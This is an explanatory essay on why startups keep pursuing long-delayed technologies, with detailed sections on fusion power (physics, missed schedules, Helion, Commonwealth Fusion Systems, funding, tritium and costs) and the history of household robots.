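# Long-delayed technology visions and why startups keep pursuing them

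## What a long-delayed technology vision is

A long-delayed technology vision is a future capability, such as electricity from nuclear fusion or a robot that does housework, that people keep working towards long after the first predicted dates for it have passed. Engineers have returned to some of these goals for more than half a century, and investors still fund new companies that pursue them.

Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei to release energy, is the clearest current case of a long-delayed technology vision. The field's trade body surveyed 23 companies in 2021 and 56 in 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026). Six companies had joined since the previous year and three had withdrawn. The industry raised a record $4.48 billion in the twelve months to July 2026, and $14.24 billion over the six years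 of the survey. Yet The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, no fusion startup had reached breakeven, the point at which the reaction releases as much energy as it takes to drive it. Andrew Holland, the industry's chief representative, acknowledged fusion's reputation for delay in the Fusion Industry Association's *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2025), where he wrote that fusion was no longer a dream always twenty years off and that companies were now building it.

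Household robots have a similar history and a similar set of new ventures. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) described a machine from 1X that unloads dishwashers and waters plants but still needs human help. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported that in October a San Francisco firm was betting that humanoids could clean cluttered, unpredictable homes, where earlier automation had struggled. The question is why capable people keep returning to goals with such a record, and whether they are wrong to do so.

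### Visions and startup premises

A technology vision describes something nobody can build yet, and it affects what people do in the meantime. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that promises give technical ventures much of their momentum, especially in the years when the work needs funding but nobody has shown that the product is useful. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who have studied such promises since 2002, adds that early hype in a new field often vastly exceeds the eventual result. A vision can therefore keep people and money committed for a long time with little evidence behind it, so its survival is only weak evidence for or against it.

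A new company depends on its startup premise, a claim about what its staff can build and by when. This premise is usually narrower than the vision and can fail even if the vision comes true. The essay *Timing Technology* gives the example of Pets.com, which bet around the year 2000 that Americans would buy pet food over the internet. They eventually did, but too late for Pets.com, whose shares fell to roughly nothing. Chewy, a later company in the same business, was worth about $30 billion by mid-2021.

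Founders can also choose a premise that requires much less than the vision. *Robot lamp maker Syncere raises $11M pre-seed led by a16z Speedrun* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a $2,699 floor lamp that folds laundry and that its maker expects to teach other chores through software updates. Such a lamp might sell well even if a general household robot remained decades away. Some companies share only the vocabulary of a vision. Compound Semiconductor's *ATLANT 3D secures $15m funding* describes a Danish firm that builds materials "atom by atom", which sounds like the molecular machinery that the engineer K. Eric Drexler described in the 1980s. The firm's process deposits atomic layers for chips, sensors and optical devices, so its success or failure would reveal very little about Drexler's idea.

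### Four events that forecasts confuse

A forecast of "fusion by 2035" could refer to any of four events. The first is a scientific demonstration, usually in a laboratory, that the effect behind the technology is real. The second is a working prototype, which does the intended job regardless of cost. The third is the first commercial sale, and the fourth is wide use, when the product has become an ordinary way of meeting the need.

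Decades can separate these events. In the late 1870s, experimenters showed that light can produce an electric current in selenium, which is called the photovoltaic effect. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and a year later it was using a panel of them to power telephone lines in Georgia. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) dates the first commercial solar plants on a public grid to 37 years after the Bell cell. Satellite builders had been buying solar cells since the 1950s, however, so the date of the "first commercial sale" depends on which market is meant.

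The date when wide use begins is also set by convention. Gross and colleagues use the year when the number of units in use, or the installed capacity for power plants, first reaches 20% of its peak. They acknowledge that 15% or 50% would also work. For technologies that are still spreading, they had to use the current total in place of the eventual peak, which tends to understate how long recent products take to reach wide use.

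By that definition, 13 technologies took a median of 32 years to go from the first laboratory prototype to wide use. The flat-screen LCD television was the fastest at 20 years, and the car was the slowest at 69. The median was 43 years for the four ways of generating electricity and 27 for the nine consumer and end-use products. Gross and colleagues could not establish why, but they point out that owners replace power stations slowly because the stations last for decades, and that engineers need time to scale up the units. Energy engineering students asked how long this process takes tend to guess eight to ten years, according to University College Cork's *How long does energy innovation take*.

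The personal computer followed a similar course. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) dates the concept to the 1950s, technical feasibility to the 1960s and the first commercial machines to 1974. Sales took off only in 1982, when they passed 3 million units, nearly four times the previous year's total. By then as many as 93 firms had been competing for few customers. The American car industry reached 233 firms during its period of slow sales from 1890 to 1908. Markets that later boom thus often have many companies and few customers at first, but the paper covers only markets that took off, and this pattern may be just as common in those that never do.

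Some 70% of fusion firms still expect a first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). That would be fusion's first commercial sale. In the sample of Gross and colleagues, wide use followed the first sale by a median of 18 years. At that pace, a plant that opened on time in 2035 would lead to wide use in the early 2050s.

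### Early, physically infeasible and economically infeasible

A technology may fail to arrive because it is early, meaning that it is possible in principle and will eventually be worth building, but lacks something that is not yet available or affordable. While it is failing, an early product can look identical to one that nobody wants. Visitors to the 1964 New York World's Fair could see a videophone, for example, but the public did not take it up. For decades commentators cited it as proof that engineers misjudge what people want, and asked who would put on makeup before making a call. Yet by 2012 people were making video calls on ordinary iPhones. *Timing Technology* offers the simpler explanation that the old videophones were not good enough.

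A technology is physically infeasible if well-tested laws of nature rule it out. An example is an electric car with a generator on its wheels that recharges the battery as the car drives, so that it never needs plugging in. The generator slows the wheels, so the motor must work harder, and because every step wastes some energy as heat, the battery drains faster than it would without the generator. (Braking systems can recharge a battery because they only recover part of the energy it has already spent.) Better parts in thirty years would reduce the waste, but they would never turn the loss into a gain.

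An economically infeasible technology would work, but it could not compete with cheaper ways of meeting the same need. For example, a household could run its appliances from an exercise bicycle. A reasonably fit adult can sustain about 100 watts, so eight hours of pedalling yields 0.8 kilowatt-hours. The average American household pays roughly 15 cents for that much electricity from the grid.

Whether a product is economically infeasible depends on its competition, so it can change. Hand-cranked radios sell because the cheaper alternative is unavailable in a power cut. If costs are falling, a product that seems hopeless today may turn out to have been only early, and people at the time can only estimate which it is. Physical infeasibility does not change with prices, though people can be mistaken about what a law of nature forbids.

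### What is missing, and how anyone would know

An early technology's bottleneck is the missing component, material, cost level or piece of knowledge that holds it back. Virtual reality had several. Inventors foresaw it in the 1950s, and companies spent heavily on consumer headsets and gloves decades before the products were any good. In an interview reproduced in *Timing Technology*, Jaron Lanier, one of the field's pioneers, blamed the price of components, including sensors, displays and batteries. No virtual-reality laboratory could have solved that problem by itself. The smartphone industry solved it by manufacturing phones in the billions, which made small, sharp screens cheap.

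Hardly anyone noticed when the bottleneck cleared, because people had stopped looking. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus and sold it to Facebook in 2014, estimated that someone could have built his headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008. His account suggests that repeated attempts are useful despite the record of failures, since someone has to check from time to time whether the missing part has become available.

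That check is easier when a technology has a figure of merit, a measured quantity that must pass a known threshold before the technology works. For a headset, one such quantity is the delay between a movement of the wearer's head and the matching change in the picture. Designers commonly aim for about a fiftieth of a second or less, because longer delays make people feel sick. Fusion researchers track the ratio of energy released to energy supplied. Outsiders can use these figures to see whether twenty years of work have brought the threshold closer. Housework robots have no measure this clear, and a video of a robot folding one shirt doesn't show how well it would handle the rest of the laundry.

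An existence proof is something in nature or engineering that already does what the vision requires. Birds were one for heavier-than-air flight, and the Sun is one for fusion. A human cleaner shows that two hands and a pair of eyes are enough equipment for housework, given a good enough brain to direct them. An existence proof shows that physics allows the result, but not whether people can achieve it with a method available to them, or at what price. The Sun, for example, holds its fuel together with its enormous gravity, which a power plant cannot reproduce.

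### How venture capital works

Most of these companies sell nothing for years, so they need investors who will fund work with an uncertain outcome. Venture capital is the main organised form of such funding. A venture firm raises a fund, which usually runs for ten years, from outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy shares in many young companies. It normally uses staged financing, in which each payment depends on progress since the last. It gets its money back when a company lists on the stock market or is bought by another company. Many investments fail, and a few large successes produce most of the returns.

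Lerner and Nanda (2020) give an early example in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*. Charles River Ventures, founded in 1970, spread its first fund of nearly $6 million over 18 companies. One of them, Electromotion, was trying to develop an electric car "a few decades before its time". Fewer than 0.5% of American firms ever receive venture capital, yet Lerner and Nanda found that it had backed 47% of the non-financial companies founded since 1980 that listed on the stock market between 1995 and 2018. A fund's ten-year life is much shorter than the 43 years a typical electricity technology took to spread. A fund can still profit by selling its shares well before a technology is widely used, provided that a buyer believes the technology will eventually spread.

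### Why these six cases

Six cases cover most of the ways such a promise can turn out. People usually call four of them unrealised: fusion power, household robots, strong AI, and molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build objects by placing molecules precisely). Strong AI here means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, not the philosophical claim that a machine could have a real mind. It fits the group least well, because as of December 2026 many people argue that it has already been realised.

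Driverless cars went through the same cycle of confident dates and embarrassed silence, but passengers in a number of cities now pay to ride in them. Because the outcome is known, we can look back and ask which of the doubts during the long delay were sound. The sixth case is included as a contrast. It covers two claims that companies have pursued for decades even though they conflict with well-tested physics: cold fusion, which would release nuclear energy near room temperature, and the "hydrino", a supposed form of hydrogen with less energy than the lowest state quantum mechanics allows. Anyone who defends fusion or household robots by citing their backers' persistence has to explain why the same argument would not support the hydrino.

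Any list of unrealised technologies leaves out the ones that succeeded, so it makes technological promises in general look worse than they were. In 1988, for example, the writer Stewart Brand published a book about the visions of the MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory whose staff expected, among other things, computers that would fit in a pocket. Much of what he described had become ordinary within two decades, and nobody now thinks of a smartphone as a long-delayed vision. The sample of Gross and colleagues has the opposite bias, because they deliberately chose technologies that had reached wide use. Their median of 32 years measures only how long successful technologies took to succeed. Neither kind of list gives the share of visions that come true, and a forecaster who relies on only one of them will pick up its bias.

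## Fusion power

A fusion power plant would turn the energy of fusion reactions into electricity. In 1952, the first US hydrogen bomb test showed that fusion can release energy on a large scale. Since then, physicists have tried to release that energy slowly, inside a machine that survives the process and produces more electricity than it uses. They have missed many target dates, but they have measured their results more carefully than people working on household robots or nanotechnology, so outsiders can check how much progress they have made.

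### Deuterium, tritium and the triple product

Most designs burn two heavy forms of hydrogen. Deuterium has one neutron in its nucleus and is plentiful in seawater. Tritium has two neutrons, is radioactive and barely exists in nature. When the two nuclei fuse, they form a helium nucleus and a spare neutron, and release 17.6 million electronvolts of energy, millions of times as much as a typical chemical reaction. The neutron carries four-fifths of that energy. In a power plant, it would pass through the machine's wall and heat a surrounding layer called the blanket, and that heat would make steam to drive a turbine. The helium nucleus has an electric charge, so it stays behind and heats the rest of the fuel.

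Because nuclei repel each other, they fuse at a useful rate only above about 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons. Engineers can hold a thin plasma in place with magnets or crush a small capsule of fuel so fast that the fuel fuses before it flies apart. Of the 56 companies in the latest industry survey, 48% use magnets, 21% crush capsules and 14% combine the two methods, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026).

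Either way, the plasma has to make heat at least as fast as it loses it. The British engineer John Lawson worked out the condition in 1955, and it needs only a few symbols. Let n be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature, and τ the confinement time, which is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat escapes. The plasma holds 3nT of heat and loses 3nT/τ every second. The helium nuclei supply (n²/4) × R × E, where R measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. Setting the supply equal to the loss gives:

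nTτ = 12T² / (R × E)

The left side is the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. Between roughly 100 and 200 million degrees, R grows about as fast as T², so the right side hardly changes and the threshold can be treated as a single number, about 3 × 10²¹, with temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV, each about 11.6 million degrees). A magnetic machine might run at 15 keV with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, and would have to hold its heat for about two seconds. A crushed capsule holds together for less than a billionth of a second, so it must be extremely dense.

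The triple product is fusion's main measure of performance. Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, experimenters increased the best value roughly ten-thousandfold, mostly in tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped magnetic machines that Soviet physicists invented. Progress then stalled for two decades because a higher value required either a much larger machine or much stronger magnets. Cold fusion has no comparable record of measured progress towards a known threshold.

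### Energy gain and net electricity

Energy gain, or Q, is the fusion energy a plasma releases divided by the energy that heaters put into it, so the two are equal at a Q of 1. In 1997 the Joint European Torus, a tokamak in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a Q of about 0.67. The helium nuclei produced by fusion carry a fifth of its energy, so at a Q of 5 they heat the plasma as much as the external heaters do.

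A fusion plant needs a Q well above 1 to have electricity to sell. Suppose its heaters deliver half of the electricity they draw to the plasma, and its turbines convert 40% of heat into electricity. For every 100 units of electricity the heaters draw, 50 reach the plasma and fusion adds 50 × Q. The turbines turn that total into 20 × (1 + Q) units of electricity, so Q must reach 4 just to power the heaters. Magnets, pumps and refrigerators need power too, so Q must be higher still for the plant to have any left to sell. Physicists therefore distinguish the plasma's gain, Q, from engineering gain, the ratio of the electricity a plant produces to the electricity it uses.

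On 5 December 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility, a laboratory in California, delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. This target gain of about 1.5 was the first above 1 in any laboratory. But the lasers consumed about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), though the laboratory usually gives a figure nearer 300. By either figure, the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used or less, and the laboratory did not try to convert it into electricity.

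By April 2025 the laboratory had raised the yield to 8.6 megajoules, just over four times the 2.08 megajoules of laser light used. That was a large improvement in less than three years, but the yield was still only 2% or 3% of the electricity the lasers drew. The facility's designers chose its lasers for weapons research in the 1990s, and more efficient ones exist. But a power plant would also have to destroy several targets every second, and the facility fires at most a few times a day.

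### Seventy years of dates

In 1955, Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner within two decades. In the loosest sense, this happened in 1958, when the Scylla machine at Los Alamos produced a brief, controlled burst of fusion reactions. But Bhabha added that the world's energy problems would then be solved for good, conflating a scientific demonstration of fusion with its wide use.

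American planners were more careful in 1976. The Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, published a programme plan with five budget paths. With the largest budget they thought they could usefully spend, the planners expected a demonstration power plant to run in 1990. Smaller budgets moved the date to 1993, 1998 or 2005. The planners expected no demonstration plant on the lowest path, which held spending roughly level.

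Congress adopted target dates for fusion in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which called for an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant around the turn of the century. The act also recommended doubling the budget in real terms within seven years, but it appropriated no money. American spending on magnetic fusion instead fell by more than half in real terms between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s.

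The test machine eventually became ITER, a giant tokamak that seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, are building in southern France. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10, but it will not generate electricity. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. A 2010 schedule moved that to 2019, and a 2016 schedule moved it to 2025. In 2024 the project's managers proposed to start research in 2034 and to burn deuterium and tritium in 2039. The machine would be more complete in 2034 than earlier schedules had planned for the first plasma. ITER's expected start was therefore ten years away in 2006, nine in both 2010 and 2016, and ten in 2024.

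### Was fusion late because it was underfunded?

Fusion researchers often answer jokes about delay by pointing to the 1976 plan. Actual American spending fell below even the plan's lowest funding path, on which the planners had forecast no demonstration plant. The researchers argue that 1990 and 1998 should not count as failed forecasts, because the funding those dates depended on never came. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since a forecast based on effort instead of years would have predicted little progress from those budgets.

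The money might not have been enough, because the plan's dates rested on estimates of how hard the remaining problems were, and such estimates proved too low where governments did pay. ITER's official cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion, and its start has slipped by 18 years. The National Ignition Facility cost about $3.5 billion and opened in 2009 with the goal of reaching ignition, a self-sustaining burn, by late 2012. It reached ignition ten years after that deadline. Neither project was short of money for most of that time, although ITER's partners divided the manufacturing among themselves for political reasons, which caused delays and expense that a national programme might have avoided.

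Fusion also needed some technology that a fusion budget could not have produced. The planners of 1976 could not have used high-temperature superconductors, which physicists discovered only in 1986 and manufacturers began to sell in useful lengths decades later. A crash programme would have had to use weaker magnets and therefore build a larger machine. Such a machine might have worked, since ITER's designers chose that approach. Low funding probably delayed fusion by many years, but the planners would probably have missed their dates even with more money.

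### Are the estimates getting shorter?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tried to test the saying that fusion is always thirty years away. They searched the literature from 1985 to 2022, found 45 publications that estimated how many years away fusion was, and grouped the estimates by whether they referred to the first fusion power on a grid or the first commercial plant. They concluded that fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 years away twenty years ago, 27.8 years away ten years ago, and 17.8 years away at the time of writing.

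These figures look like averages of what researchers said in each period, but they are points on a curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted to the estimates for first grid power. Adding each one to its year gives the date that researchers were supposedly expecting:

| Year of estimate | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

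The first expected date for a fusion plant has passed without one. Between 1992 and 2012, the expected date slipped by almost three decades. It then held steady for the next ten years, as one would hope if the field was on schedule.

The data are too thin to support much of this. Only one of the estimates for first grid power dates from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", so the figure for 1992 depends heavily on that remark. Takeda and colleagues also counted jokes as estimates, reasoning that an author who repeats one probably shares its sentiment. About a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the saying. One of these, counted as a forecast of fifty years, is a book whose author wanted to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away. Most of the jokes are in the commercial group, where the fitted curve peaks at 53 years in 2001.

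Straight lines fitted to the data slope down by 2.5 years per decade for first grid power and 4.3 for commercial plants. Neither slope is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.17), so chance could easily have produced them. The curves fit significantly better, but they mainly show that pessimism peaked in the early 2000s. Takeda also has a stake in the answer, having co-founded Kyoto Fusioneering, which sells equipment to fusion developers.

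The companies' own forecasts have held steady for a shorter period, from 2021 to 2026. Physics World reported that more than two-thirds of the firms in the industry's 2021 survey expected fusion electricity on the grid in the 2030s, and the share was much the same in 2026. But because the forecast covers a whole decade, it could stay the same even if the companies' expected dates slipped by a few years.

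### Helion

Helion Energy, a company near Seattle, has made the industry's boldest promises. Its machine forms a ring of plasma at each end of a long tube and fires the two rings at each other at up to 1.6 million kilometres an hour. They merge, magnets compress them, and the fuel fuses in a fraction of a millisecond. The plasma then expands against the magnetic field and drives a current in the surrounding coils, so the plant would need no steam or turbine.

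Direct recovery would greatly lower the gain the machine needs. Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* argues that the company could produce net electricity with a Q below 1 if it recovered 95% of the energy it put in. The steam-plant arithmetic above supports this. If heating and recovery were each 95% efficient, and the coils captured the fusion energy equally well, a Q of about 0.11 would be enough. At 85% each, Q would have to be almost 0.4, and at 70%, just over 1. The design therefore depends on very low electrical losses. It also depends on the fuel, because coils cannot capture the energy of neutrons. Helion eventually wants to burn deuterium with helium-3, a rare form of helium. This mix yields fewer energetic neutrons but needs about 200 million degrees.

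Helion has missed its target dates for most of its history. SNS's *HELION* (2025) reprints a list of old press quotations, including a 2014 hope of net energy within three years and a 2015 forecast of a 50-megawatt pilot plant by 2019. The list began as a Reddit post, so any single item is weak evidence. In 2021 Helion said that Polaris, its seventh prototype, would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. In July 2025 a spokesperson still expected Polaris to generate electricity that year, according to S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025).

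In 2023 Helion agreed to sell Microsoft power from a fusion plant it had not yet designed. The plant, later named Orion, was to open by 2028 and supply 50 megawatts by 2029, with financial penalties if Helion failed, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. Proctor (2026) reports in *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy* that the company raised $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion.

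Three months later, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company had removed from its website the forecast that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion now promised "initial operations" that year, without defining them. An executive had told a conference that summer that there was no chance the plant would reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Helion had also changed the goal for Polaris from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that the machine turn some fusion energy into electricity, however much power it uses. The company said that "net electricity" lacked a clear definition in the industry. A week after the report, Helion added $35 million to the June round, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026). Investors can tolerate a missed date if they still expect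 the shares to gain value. *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (Heatmap News, 2026) reported that by November the company was aiming for full power by the end of 2030.

Outside physicists have raised a more basic doubt. Helion's projected gains require the fuel nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons, because hot electrons lose energy as radiation. A group led by Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics argued in February 2026 that ordinary collisions would even out the temperatures and make the requirements much harder to meet. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, calculated that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed wrong "by orders of magnitude". John Slough, whose research led to the company, now believes that firing the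 plasmas together so violently will destroy their confinement.

Helion replies that its pulses end before the nuclei have time to cool or the instabilities have time to grow. Measurements from Polaris could largely settle whether this is true, but the company publishes very little peer-reviewed plasma data. Helion itself still has questions about how the rings form and merge. GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed* described a machine about an eighth the size of Polaris that Helion was building to study them, roughly two years before it had to settle the final design of a power plant. Building such a machine is sensible, but it suggests that Helion agreed to sell electricity before it understood the plasma.

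### Commonwealth Fusion Systems

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, has a more conventional plan. It is building a tokamak called SPARC, whose main new component is the magnet. The maximum plasma pressure a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of the field's strength. Fusion power per cubic metre rises roughly with the square of the pressure, and so roughly with the fourth power of the field. SPARC's field can reach 12.2 tesla against ITER's 5.3, which in principle allows about 28 times as much power from each cubic metre. A much smaller machine can then do a similar job, and a company can build it faster.

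The stronger field comes from high-temperature superconductors, ceramic materials that carry large currents without resistance in magnetic fields too strong for ITER's niobium-based magnets. According to Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a company article, reviewers of the early design mainly doubted that anyone could build such magnets. CFS tested a large prototype in 2021, and a $1.8 billion funding round followed. Staged financing was especially useful here because the company could address the worst bottleneck first, at a fraction of the cost of a reactor, before investors paid for the reactor itself.

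SPARC should produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power at a Q above 10, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). A power plant called ARC would follow in Virginia and deliver about 400 megawatts of electricity in the early 2030s. Google has agreed to buy some of its output. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has also fallen behind schedule. In 2021 it expected SPARC to show net energy by 2025, but in August 2026 its chief executive called the machine "about 80% complete", according to Trabish's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (2026). Shankland said that operation would begin in the coming months.

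The case for SPARC is stronger than the case for Helion's machine, because decades of published tokamak results let outsiders estimate how the plasma will behave. The design also has a margin, since a fifth of its intended gain would still exceed a Q of 1. But SPARC will run in short pulses, and it has neither a turbine nor a blanket to make tritium. If it succeeds, the company will still have to attempt both for the first time with ARC.

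### Record funding and a first listing

The industry raised a record $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026. World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025) put the previous year's figure at $2.64 billion. The six-year total of $14.24 billion is less than the cost of ITER, and the funding is highly concentrated. Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised a further $1 billion in August 2026 and estimates that its $4 billion total is about 30% of all the capital the industry has attracted. Fusion for Energy's *Investment in fusion private sector initiatives reaches 13 billion EUR* (2025) counted more widely and found 77 companies and €13 billion by September 2025, with 53% of the money in the United States and 34% in China.

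General Fusion of Canada became the first company devoted solely to fusion to go public when it began trading on the Nasdaq on 13 July 2026. It merged with a listed shell company, a quicker route than an ordinary share offering, and received about $150 million in cash. Nichols (2026) noted in *General Fusion begins trading on Nasdaq* that the firm had raised $400 million since its founding in 2002, had no revenue, and had laid off staff and publicly appealed for money a year earlier.

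General Fusion is publicly listed, but its physics is still at an early stage. The company compresses a magnetised plasma mechanically. In June 2026, its test machine heated electrons to 0.72 keV, or about 8.4 million degrees, according to the Taiwanese news report *General Fusion 成為首家上市的核融合公司* (蕃新聞, 2026). It next aims to reach 1 keV and then 10 keV, and plans a commercial plant for the mid-2030s.

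### After Q exceeds 1

A machine that passes a Q of 1, or even 10, will leave four problems largely unsolved. The first is fuel. A plant that produced a gigawatt of fusion power for a year would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium. The world's civilian stock, mostly a by-product of Canadian-designed fission reactors, is only a few tens of kilograms, and half of any stock decays about every 12 years. Plants will therefore have to breed their own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons strike it.

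The margin for breeding tritium is small because each reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and supplies one neutron, and some neutrons will escape or hit something other than lithium. Designers plan to add beryllium or lead, which release extra neutrons when a fast one strikes them. TechSpot pointed out that nobody has yet bred tritium outside laboratory conditions. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that the industry has yet to work seriously on this problem and is leaving it to the national laboratories.

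The same neutrons damage the machine. They knock atoms out of place in the steel, create gas bubbles inside it and make parts of it radioactive. Engineers have tested materials in fission reactors, but most neutrons there carry much less energy, and engineers have no source that reproduces years of exposure inside a fusion plant. The firms in the 2026 survey ranked neutron-resistant materials as their top long-term challenge, ahead of power efficiency and tritium supply.

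Damage and repairs limit how much of the year a fusion plant can run. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds or less. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, has warned that one failure inside the plasma chamber could close a plant for months because its radioactive interior will make repairs slow. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant will produce net electricity by the late 2030s. He would then allow about ten years for testing, which puts a commercial reactor around mid-century.

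Uptime matters so much because nearly all of a fusion plant's cost is in building it. Suppose a plant costs $8,000 per kilowatt to build and its owners must pay lenders and shareholders 8% of that each year. Those payments add about $81 to the cost of each megawatt-hour if the plant runs 90% of the time, and about $146 if it runs half the time. Staff, repairs and replacement walls are extra.

General Fusion projects a total cost of $64 to $73 per megawatt-hour. In June 2025, the investment bank Lazard estimated the cost of power from new, unsubsidised American plants at $38 to $78 for large solar farms, $37 to $86 for onshore wind and $141 to $220 for fission. If General Fusion's projection held, fusion would cost about half as much as new fission and compete with the more expensive solar and wind sites. Fusion power could also sell for more than solar or wind power, because data centres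 and factories want electricity at night and in still weather.

But the projection comes from a company that has not yet reached a tenth of the temperature it needs. On the assumptions above, the plant would have to cost less than about $7,000 per kilowatt even if running it were free, whereas the two newest American fission reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost more than $15,000. A fusion plant needs no defence against a runaway chain reaction, which should save money. But it does need superconducting magnets or giant lasers, equipment to make tritium and robots to replace its walls, none of which a fission plant needs. Fusion's competitors also keep getting cheaper. Solar panels cost $6 per watt in 2000 and 12 cents in 2026, according to TechSpot. Fusion could therefore work technically and still be uneconomic, at least wherever sunlight, wind and batteries can do the same work.

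## Household robots

Since *The Jetsons* put a mechanical maid on television in 1962, people have imagined a household robot as one machine that does many different chores in a home nobody has prepared for it. The Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that iRobot launched in 2002 for about $200, meets only part of that description. It works in ordinary homes, but it does only one chore, and someone has to clear away socks and charging cables first because it cannot pick them up.

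Dishwashers and washing machines also do one chore each, and they do it well because their designers changed the chore to suit the machine. A dishwasher sprays hot water at a rack of plates, so it never has to hold and scrub one. The work left for a robot is mostly the handling between these machines: clearing the table, loading the rack, folding clothes and putting them away. Like a fusion plant, a robot that could do all this would still have to compete with cheaper alternatives, in this case hired cleaners and unpaid family members.

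### Companies that tried

Some of the first sellers of household robots were frauds. In the 1970s, Quasar Industries of New Jersey advertised a home robot called Klatu that would clean, mow the lawn and walk the dog. It could not do even half of that, according to the Chinese news article *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (爱范儿, 2026). At demonstrations, a hidden operator steered it by radio.

Honest companies followed in the early 1980s. Nolan Bushnell, the founder of the video game company Atari, started Androbot. Its Topo robot rolled around the house under the control of a home computer but had no working arms. Heathkit, which sold electronics by mail, began selling the HERO 1 in 1982 for about $1,500 as a kit. It had an optional arm and 4 kilobytes of memory, enough for about two pages of text. The HERO 1 served schools and hobbyists well for learning robotics, but both machines failed as household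 robots because they could do too little.

Joseph Engelberger, who had helped create the first industrial robot, turned to service robots in 1984. Hospitals bought his HelpMate robot, which carried meals and supplies along corridors, a much easier setting than a home. He then wanted to build a robot to help elderly people at home but could not raise enough money to try. Capability would have been an obstacle, and so would price, since a single industrial arm then cost tens of thousands of dollars.

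By 2010 robots could do some housework, but extremely slowly. Willow Garage, a Californian research company, had built the PR2, a $400,000 robot with wheels and two arms, for laboratories. Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed one to fold towels it had not seen before. The robot lifted a towel from a pile, turned it in front of its cameras, located the corners from the geometry of the edges, and gripped two of them. It folded all 50 towels in the main test, but took an average of 1,478 seconds (nearly 25 minutes) per towel. A load of 20 would have taken more than eight hours. The PR2 would have been too expensive and too slow to succeed as a household product.

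The next group of companies made home robots that did not attempt chores. Jibo, founded by the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, sold an $899 talking robot that sat on a table. Kuri, from a Bosch subsidiary, roamed the house taking pictures, and Anki made small, toy-like robots. All three ventures ended in 2018 or 2019. Jibo and Kuri failed mainly for lack of demand, because smart speakers did most of the same things for a fraction of the price. Anki found demand at toy prices, but too little to cover its development costs, and it closed when a funding round fell through. These results are weak evidence about demand for a robot that does the laundry, because none of these robots could do it.

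Two companies tried to automate laundry folding. Seven Dreamers of Japan developed Laundroid, a cabinet that took several minutes to fold each garment and that the company planned to sell for about $16,000. The machine fell short on both capability and price, and the company went bankrupt in 2019. FoldiMate promised a machine for under $1,000 that would fold clothes after the owner clipped them on one by one. It closed without delivering any machines, having failed to make one that was capable enough at the promised price.

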